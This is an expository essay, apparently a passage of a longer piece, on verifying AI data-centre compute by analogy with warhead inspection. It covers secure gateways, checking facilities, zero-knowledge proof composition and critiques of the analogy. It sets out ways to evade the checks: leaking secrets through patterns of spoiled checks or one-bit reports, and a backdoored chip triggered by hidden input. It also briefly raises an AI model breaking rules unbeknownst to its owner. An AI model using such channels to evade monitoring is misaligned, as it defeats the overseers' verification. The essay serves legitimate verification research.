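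They raised these objections in response to a longer draft that Cankaya wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. The draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, places the gateway's ideas in a complete system that includes the checking facility. Cankaya posted it on LessWrong in June as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, and readers debated it there.

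One commenter objected that exact repetition requires all the software involved to behave identically each time, which any update could break. The commenter argued that this requirement would burden honest and dishonest hosts alike and push serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that most software for running trained models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this but maintained that training was harder. Cankaya also thought it sensible to start with trained models and rely on later audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

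Two commenters raised the problem of false alarms. Some of the rules in the overview concern what people use a model for, and the AI agents in the facility would sometimes misjudge whether a use was permitted. The overview relies on deterrence, since a state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid being caught even once. But if the agents often flag innocent work, a cheating host can pass off real violations as false alarms, and the inspector may learn to ignore the alarms. The overview acknowledges this problem and proposes testing to find the common causes of error and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest, but it does not specify the procedure.

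Another commenter noted that the system is useless against data centres the inspector does not know about. Cankaya agreed, and called this mainly a political problem outside the draft's scope. Cankaya suggested that the inspector could check training spread over several data centres by sampling the links between them at random, without the host knowing which link or when. Someone else asked about an AI model that breaks the rules without its owner's knowledge, since its traffic would match its hashes and it might not fear being caught.

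### Who checks the checking facility

The gateway never shows the inspector the host's data, but a computer eventually has to read them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a "mutually verified data center" for this. If both sides had to trust every computer in it, they would again need the shared chip that Cankaya and colleagues set out to avoid. The gateway paper leaves the facility outside its scope.

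In the overview, both sides bring their own computers, as they do at the gateway. The inspector sends a challenge into a sealed room through a one-way optical link, and the host supplies the data. Each side's computers separately check the data against the hashes, rerun the calculation and apply the agreed rules. If the two verdicts match, the result leaves through a forwarding device that both sides monitor with splitters. If they differ, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

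Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are the hardest to check. The draft proposes having a small, simple computer supervise a powerful one. The small computer passes on the inputs but withholds the answer the host has claimed, so a corrupted chip lacks the result it would need to fake. This protection could fail if the host's side made the powerful chip, because the host also supplies the inputs and could hide the desired answer in a user's request. The chip would behave correctly until that data triggered it, like a warhead detector with a hidden switch triggered by the object being measured.

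The two sites have different tasks:

| | Secure Gateway Device | Checking facility |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets it handles | All the traffic | Samples of traffic, and the model's weights |
| Task | Hashing, and rewriting headers | Rerunning the model and judging how people used it |
| Result | One correct hash for each group of packets | A verdict that may depend on judgement |
| Size | Spread across the connections | Perhaps three server racks |

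The host can check a hash exactly, but it can check a verdict only as reliably as its own software can reproduce it. The overview calls for the two sides' computers to share little hardware or code, so that one flaw does not corrupt both, and for their verdicts to be identical. Both requirements can be met when the question is whether a model is on an approved list. But two honest programs built separately will sometimes disagree about whether a conversation helped someone plan a fraud.

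The rule that both sides must agree also protects a cheating host. The host's computer can reject any unfavourable verdict, and the inspector will then see a disagreement that might be a malfunction and doesn't prove a violation. Repeated disagreements would be suspicious, but the inspector would need access to the data to show who was at fault.

The inspector could exploit faults as well. His computer might deliberately give a wrong verdict in some checks, and he would see the pattern of missing results from outside. The overview counts one leaked bit per fault and calls for an agreed limit on faults, but the choice of which checks to spoil can leak more than one bit per fault. If the inspector orders 10,000 checks a day and the sides tolerate 100 faults, the pattern can carry about 800 bits a day, enough to leak the two-page training method in 40 days. If they tolerate only one fault a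 day, the same leak would take more than six years.

Cankaya adds in the LessWrong version that even a few leaked bits could matter in this room, because the inspector's programmable machines would be working on weights, training data and customers' data. The host therefore has to control them more strictly than anything in the main data centre. The inspector also has to be sure that nobody has altered his machines in the host's building. He can choose trustworthy machines at home, but after that he depends on chain of custody, as he would with a warhead detector. The draft relies on cameras, sensors and vetted guards from different backgrounds, and three racks are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

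The draft's alternative would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs. The host would prove that a particular calculation gave a particular answer, without any inspector's machine touching the secret data. Proving every request would take far too much computation, but proving a random sample is more practical. Using a published figure of about 803 seconds on one chip per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a data centre of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, the inspector could be 95 per cent sure that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times larger to take ten times as much computation. The inspector would still need a way to judge what people had used the model for, since a proof that the declared model produced an answer does not show that the agreement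 allowed that use.

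## Why guarantees that hold separately can fail together

In the room for checking an AI data centre's traffic, as in the shielded room at Sarov, the host wants nothing secret to leave and the inspector wants a true verdict. Engineers usually argue for these guarantees separately, and each argument may be correct. The guarantees can still fail when one device must provide both, because each argument depends on an assumption about who handles the device and when, and the other side's precautions can make that assumption false.

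### The two guarantees in symbols

Let *x* stand for the secret, such as a model's weights or the full measurement of a warhead. The two sides agree on a rule that turns *x* into one bit, *b*, which is 1 if the item meets the declaration and 0 otherwise. The device takes in *x* and shows *b*.

Macdonald and Kemp judge a warhead protocol by its completeness (it accepts genuine warheads), soundness (it rejects false ones) and privacy (it protects the secret). Completeness mainly requires a reliable instrument, but soundness and privacy need careful definitions because they have to hold against an opponent.

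Secrecy concerns *V*, everything the inspector ever sees, including the lamp, the time the measurement took, and anything he later finds inside the device. Secrecy holds if some procedure *S*, given only *b*, produces results with the same probabilities as *V*. The inspector could run *S* himself, so the inspection teaches him nothing beyond *b*.

Soundness holds if, for every false item and whatever the host does, the inspector accepts with a probability of at most ε. "Whatever the host does" includes altering the device. Let *e* be the rate at which the agreed design passes false items, and let δ be the chance that the device in the room differs from that design without the inspector noticing. Then

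ε ≤ *e* + δ.

If the design errs once in 10,000 measurements and the host has a 5 per cent chance (δ) of altering the device unnoticed, the limit on the overall chance of failure is about 5 per cent. A better detector would hardly lower this limit, because nearly all of it comes from δ, which only authentication and custody reduce.

Few real instruments meet the secrecy condition exactly, so a host has to decide which small leaks it can tolerate. Macdonald and Kemp suggest that the host score the leak of each warhead property separately, then combine the scores, giving more weight to the properties it most wants to protect. They expect the host to keep the weights private because the weights are sensitive too. An inspector may therefore never learn why the host prefers one protocol to another.

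### When the inspector looks inside

Suppose the inspector opens the device after it has measured the item, while one byte of the item's mass is still in memory. The lamp alone revealed only *b*, and opening an unused device would have revealed only the agreed design. But *V* now contains both *b* and the byte. A procedure given only *b* has to guess the byte, and if all 256 values are equally likely, it has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The inspector can simply read the byte, so secrecy has failed, although the measurement and the examination were each safe alone.

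The host could allow the examination if it knew that everything left in the device depended only on *b*. It would have to establish this for every physical trace, including ones the designers didn't think of as memory, such as the faint radioactivity of a used bubble detector.

If the inspector opens the device before the measurement, he sees no secret. He knows what was in the device at that moment, but δ also covers everything that could happen to it between then and the measurement. No test can reduce that part of δ, so soundness depends on seals, cameras and guards.

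If the host then runs its own private check, it has another chance to alter the device, and δ rises again. This last-access problem goes away only if one side gives up the last private check, or if both sides examine the device together, using only tests they are willing to let the other watch.

An inspector can also break secrecy without opening anything. He might reasonably ask to vary the threshold while the real item is in the machine, to check that the lamp isn't wired to show green at every setting. Suppose the item holds between 2 and 6 kg of plutonium. If he halves the remaining range each time, ten yes/no answers locate the mass to within about 4 grams. Each run reveals only one agreed bit, but the ten runs together reveal the mass the barrier was built to hide. In Macdonald and Kemp's model, the inspector learns less from each repeat of a measurement, but he can avoid this limit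 if he can choose a new threshold each time. The agreement therefore has to limit the number and settings of the runs as well as the output of each.

### Two safe protocols that leak together

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same problem. Goldreich and Krawczyk, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, constructed two protocols that are each zero-knowledge when run alone but reveal a secret when run at the same time.

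Both protocols use a large public collection of sets of strings. For example, there might be 1,024 sets, each holding 1,024 strings out of about a trillion possible ones. Given the number of a randomly chosen set, no efficient program can find a string that belongs to it. Nor can any efficient program distinguish a random member of a set from a string chosen at random from all the possible ones. The prover can find members easily because it has unlimited computing power.

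In the first protocol, the prover names a set and the verifier sends back a string. If the string belongs to that set, the prover reveals the secret. This is safe on its own because the verifier has almost no chance of finding such a string. In the second protocol, the verifier names a set and the prover sends him a random member of it. This is also safe on its own, because the verifier could have picked a random string himself and nobody could efficiently tell it from the one the prover sent.

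A verifier who runs both at once can do the following:

1. The prover, in the first protocol, names set 417.
2. The verifier, in the second protocol, asks for a member of set 417.
3. The prover sends one.
4. The verifier returns that string in the first protocol.
5. The prover reveals the secret.

The prover has followed both protocols correctly. The argument for the first protocol relied on the verifier having no way to obtain a member of the set, but the second protocol gave him one.

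The example is contrived, but it disproves the general claim that two zero-knowledge protocols stay zero-knowledge when run together, and it needs no unproven assumption. Goldreich and Krawczyk also mention an example by Feige and Shamir that works with a prover of ordinary computing power but rests on unproven assumptions. Running protocols one after the other is safer, but only under a stricter definition of zero knowledge than the original, one that allows for a verifier who already has information from elsewhere. Even protocols that meet this stricter definition can stop being zero-knowledge when run in parallel.

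This affects the common practice of repeating a proof to make it more convincing. If a cheating prover survives one round half the time, 20 rounds reduce its chance to about one in a million. Running all 20 at once would be faster. But Goldreich and Krawczyk prove that a three-message proof with a negligible chance of cheating can meet the standard test of zero knowledge only for claims that a computer could efficiently settle without any prover. The test requires a single simulator that works for every verifier and treats the verifier as a closed box. Every zero-knowledge protocol known at the time passed it. For harder claims, the result means that the usual method cannot prove that the parallel versions don't leak, but it does not show that they do.

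The preloaded detectors for warheads avoid this trouble if the host uses fresh random noise for each one. But suppose a machine repeated its random numbers and gave two detectors for the same position an identical preload averaging 4,200 counts, and the warhead then added about 800 to each. Each total would look right on its own, at 5,000 ± 71. But when the inspector subtracts one from the other, the preload cancels. The difference then varies by about 40 counts, the square root of the 1,600 the warhead added to the pair, compared with about 100 for two properly prepared detectors. From a hundred such pairs, the inspector could estimate the secret count as 800, give or take about 115.

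### Allowing for everything else that is running

Designers would like a guarantee that holds whatever else is going on, and *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) defines one. It compares a real protocol with an imaginary process in which all parties give their secrets to a completely trustworthy person, who does the calculation and tells each party only that party's result. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage with it than in the imaginary process. The American physicist who played the part of an information barrier in the 2008 exercise came close to being this trusted person.

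Earlier definitions compared the real process with the imaginary one only at the beginning and the end. Canetti adds an "environment", which represents everything outside the protocol, including other protocols, their attackers and human users. A protocol passes the test if the environment cannot distinguish the two processes, even though it can exchange information with the attacker at any moment. Such a protocol stays secure alongside any number of others. Canetti notes that some natural protocols pass the older test but become insecure as soon as two copies run at once under a coordinated attack.

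This stricter guarantee is hard to obtain with only two parties. General methods exist if most of the participants are honest, but an inspection has two sides and either may cheat. *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-up Assumptions* (Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell, 2004) showed that two parties cannot achieve it for a wide class of tasks unless they start from something they both trust. Cryptographers have shown that tamper-proof hardware can serve as this starting point, but that helps warhead inspectors very little because they do not have such hardware.

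### When one side has corrupted the set-up

The zero-knowledge proofs in the warhead passport scheme depend on public parameters, called a common reference string, that somebody has to generate. The string lets the prover convince the verifier with a single message instead of an exchange of questions and answers. The usual security arguments apply only if whoever generated the string was honest.

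In *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016) asked which security guarantees of a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof survive if whoever generated its public parameters cheated. They were responding to the case of Dual EC, a random number generator that America's National Security Agency had designed and pressed standards bodies to adopt. Its parameters included two points on a mathematical curve, and anyone who knew a certain number relating them could predict the generator's output. The agency said it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. In 2014, researchers showed that someone with the secret number could break encrypted internet connections that used Dual EC.

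Bellare and colleagues point out that each guarantee is easy to keep without the other. A prover that sends the secret itself can't fool anyone, whatever the string is. If the verifier accepts everything, the prover can send an empty message, which reveals nothing. So they studied which combinations of guarantees can hold together. Some of these involve witness indistinguishability, a weaker form of secrecy in which the verifier can't tell which of several valid secrets the prover used, and which gives no protection if there is only one.

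| With an honest string | Also with a corrupted string | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Soundness | Only for claims the verifier could settle alone |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Zero knowledge | Yes, under a strong assumption |
| Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Both | Yes, under a standard assumption |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Witness indistinguishability | Yes, if ordinary one-message proofs exist |

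The proof of the impossible case is short:

1. If a system is zero-knowledge, a simulator can make a normal-looking string with a hidden trapdoor, and use the trapdoor to write convincing proofs without the secret.
2. If soundness survives corruption, nobody can write an acceptable proof of a false claim under any string, including the simulator's.
3. Take any claim, run the simulator and check its proof. If the claim is true, the proof passes, because otherwise it would look different from a real one. If the claim is false, the proof fails, because of step 2.
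4. Anyone can therefore settle the claim alone, and the prover was unnecessary.

The theorem rules out only one-message proofs that have ordinary zero knowledge when the string is generated honestly and remain sound when it is corrupted. Secrecy can still hold with a corrupted string, and so can soundness if the designers accept the weaker form of secrecy.

### How far the theorem carries over to inspections

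The theorem does not apply to proofs with several rounds of questions and answers. Goldreich and Krawczyk cite five-message zero-knowledge proofs for every claim that a computer can check quickly given the right evidence. These proofs need no shared string, but they do rest on a cryptographic assumption. Their simulator typically reads the verifier's question and then starts again with an answer that fits. A cheating prover cannot restart the exchange, so this method does not help it. Similarly, Bob could invent a record of the marble game because he could choose the cups and the buckets together, whereas Alice had to fill the buckets before he chose.

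Another reason the theorem does not apply directly to warheads is that it assumes both sides hold the claim. In the example of a number that is not prime, both know the number and only its factors are secret. An inspector standing beside a sealed container does not have the item inside, so he couldn't settle the claim alone even if he had a simulator.

A similar but simpler argument does apply. Suppose that secrecy holds, that the host can predict every choice the inspector makes, and that the host could have altered everything the inspector relies on. The procedure *S* can then produce everything the inspector sees from *b* = 1 alone. The host can build *S* into the box, present an empty drum, and show the inspector exactly what a genuine warhead would have shown, so he will accept the drum as often as he would accept a real weapon. The green lamp wired permanently on is the simplest version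 of *S*.

An inspector who respects the host's secrets therefore needs either something the host could not have altered or a choice the host could not foresee. The old processor in the Apple IIe is meant to be a part the host could not have planned to corrupt. Randomly swapping preloaded detectors relies on the inspector's unpredictable choice.

The second line of the table is more encouraging, because it suggests that the inspector could supply the equipment. If secrecy survives a corrupted string, the verifier can make the string himself. He can rely on soundness because he knows he made the string honestly, and the prover's secret is protected even if he did not. In Bellare and colleagues' design, the prover first checks that the string has the right mathematical form and stops if it does not. They warn that one-message proofs do not correspond exactly to two-message exchanges. In the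 trusted clusters proposed for AI, the inspector similarly brings computers that the host need not trust, because the host controls every way out of the room. Unlike the mathematical check, which covers every possible string, guards and shielding cover only the routes that somebody has thought of.

### The cases compared

The table compares the main designs by asking the same questions of each. "Last private access" means the last time one side could handle or load the device without the other watching.

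| Design | Who built it | Last private access | When the inspector checks it | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo packages (planned) | Soviet inspectors built the cryptographic module | American host, while shuffling the sealed packages | With every signed report | The mechanism that destroys an opened package |
| AVNG at Sarov | Host's laboratory, with American review | Host | During design and at the 2009 demonstration | That it treats weapon parts like test sources |
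| British and Norwegian barrier | Both sides, to one design | Host, in the 2009 exercise | Before use, and most modules afterwards | The processing module |
| Randomly selected copies (proposed) | Both sides | Neither, if the seals hold | Other copies, before the measurement | The seals, and the laboratory's skill |
| Preloaded bubble detectors | Host | Host, before the inspector's choice | Spare tubes before use, some used tubes afterwards | The reference item, and custody of the preloads |
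| Guarantee processor on an AI chip (proposed) | Manufacturers that both sides monitor | Host, for years | Samples before use, then random visits | The enclosure, and a design without a backdoor |
| Trusted cluster for AI (proposed) | Inspector | Inspector, before the machines enter | Before they enter the host's building | Custody there, and tests for false records |
| Traffic gateway for AI (proposed) | Each side builds its own processors | Each side, for its own | Continuously, through glass splitters | That the data centre has no other exit |

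When the inspector can check equipment after use, the parts he checks hold no secret. He can supply the machine himself only if the host controls what leaves it, and the silo scheme showed that reading every message does not give the host enough control.

### Random choice, erasure and not recording

The designers' remedies affect different parts of the formal statement. Random choice limits δ, or removes the need for a trusted component, as long as the host must commit before the inspector chooses. It does not protect secrecy, and with copies of a device it still leaves the host its one-in-*N* chance.

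Erasure protects secrecy by making everything left in the device independent of *x*. If the host fully trusted the erasure, it could let the inspector take home the copy he had used, and the one-in-*N* chance would largely disappear.

But erasing the measurement data can also erase evidence of cheating. If the host had loaded a false program into volatile memory, the program would disappear along with the data, and the inspector would find no trace of it. He can rule this out only if the device runs programs from memory that nobody can rewrite, as the AVNG was designed to do, and if he can confirm that it has no other way of running a program.

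Disposable equipment is a more drastic way to remove the secret. Philippe and colleagues credit Fisch, Freund and Naor (2014) with the first attempt to formalize zero-knowledge proofs about physical objects. That work gave examples for particular properties but no method for proving properties in general. The following year, *Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2015) addressed the wider problem of how parties who each hold a physical object can compute something from all the objects while revealing only the answer. Once the parties dispose of a circuit, it cannot leak, but the inspector cannot examine it either, so he has to rely on his earlier checks.

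Designs that never record the secret largely avoid the conflict over later examination. But the host bears more of the risk, because its own mistakes can reveal secret information about the warhead.

Some designs combine these remedies. The bubble detectors use random choice and never record the secret, and the trusted cluster repeats randomly chosen work and lets the host erase the storage. Each combination needs its own argument that it works, because one remedy may remove something the other relies on. For example, erasing storage can destroy evidence of tampering.

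### Where AI differs from a warhead

An information barrier for warheads performs one small calculation on one object in a few minutes, and both sides can agree on exactly what the answer should be. Rules for AI may require a judgement on which two honest programs give different answers, but the formal definition of soundness assumes that each item is either valid or false. Without an agreed rule for *b*, nobody can say how often the device is wrong.

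An AI device also works for years, and one that reports a single bit an hour releases 8,760 bits a year. If a saboteur could choose those bits freely, one device would need over three and a half years to send the two-page description of a training method, but 100 devices could do it in two weeks, with each report still within the agreed limit of one bit.

Chain of custody protects a physical object because the object can be in only one place. An intact seal on a container shows that the warhead has not left. A hash can show that a file of weights has not changed, but not that nobody has copied it. The owner still has the weights after a theft, and so may not notice it. The host of an AI inspection therefore has more reason to fear a small failure of secrecy than the host of a warhead inspection does, and an inspector who has seen a model destroyed cannot assume that no copies remain.

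Computation has an important advantage for inspectors because they can have it repeated. No host will let them open a warhead to see whether the detector was right, but a trusted cluster can check the work of the host's chips by rerunning it. The secret then has to enter the cluster, so the two sides face the same questions about the cluster as about the host's chips. Rerunning the work also comes too late if the inspectors wanted to prevent it.

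### Published warnings against the analogy

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew a fairly hopeful lesson from nuclear history. He reviewed treaties on non-proliferation, arms limitation and nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type. Weaker earlier systems had failed, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections.

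That record provides little evidence about the conflict between secrecy and soundness. The systems Baker reviewed tracked nuclear material, missiles and explosions. Their inspectors mostly made simple measurements and did not have to establish that a sealed object was a genuine warhead. Methods that had to provide both secrecy and soundness have never been used under a treaty. Baker does recognize the problem, since his hopes for AI depend on states first developing secure, privacy-preserving ways to inspect chips. He also expects states to accept a smaller burden for AI verification than for nuclear verification, because they currently give AI security a low priority.

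Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more sceptical. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic." Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, since each side accepted that it was vulnerable to the other. A state that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no similar reason to accept limits, and measuring devices cannot give it one.

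Daley also describes a feedback loop. A host that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves them less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the host's fear. Better analysis speeds up the whole loop. Even a series of narrow reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, and a rival could store the reports and study them with future AI systems. Canetti's environment covers this threat in principle, but a designer would have to include in it the satellite pictures, hiring records and power data that Daley mentions.

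Zero-knowledge methods weaken the loop by allowing more certainty about a claim without more exposure. Daley accepts that they can limit what a record reveals under stated assumptions. He notes that recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but says that whether this could work for a whole system against a hostile state "remains conjecture." He gives no measurements for the loop itself, so it is a plausible but undemonstrated account of how negotiations might fail.

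He adds that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." This is a serious objection to relying only on later audits, because a nuclear inspector who finds a missing warhead can at least demand its return, but no government can reliably recall a file that others have copied.

The mathematics also doesn't determine how small ε has to be. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometer readings were not always enough to distinguish a test from an earthquake. If 50 tremors had gone unexplained in a year and one had been a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven a 14 per cent chance. Daley regards both inspection numbers as political judgements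 about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that would have required on-site inspections.
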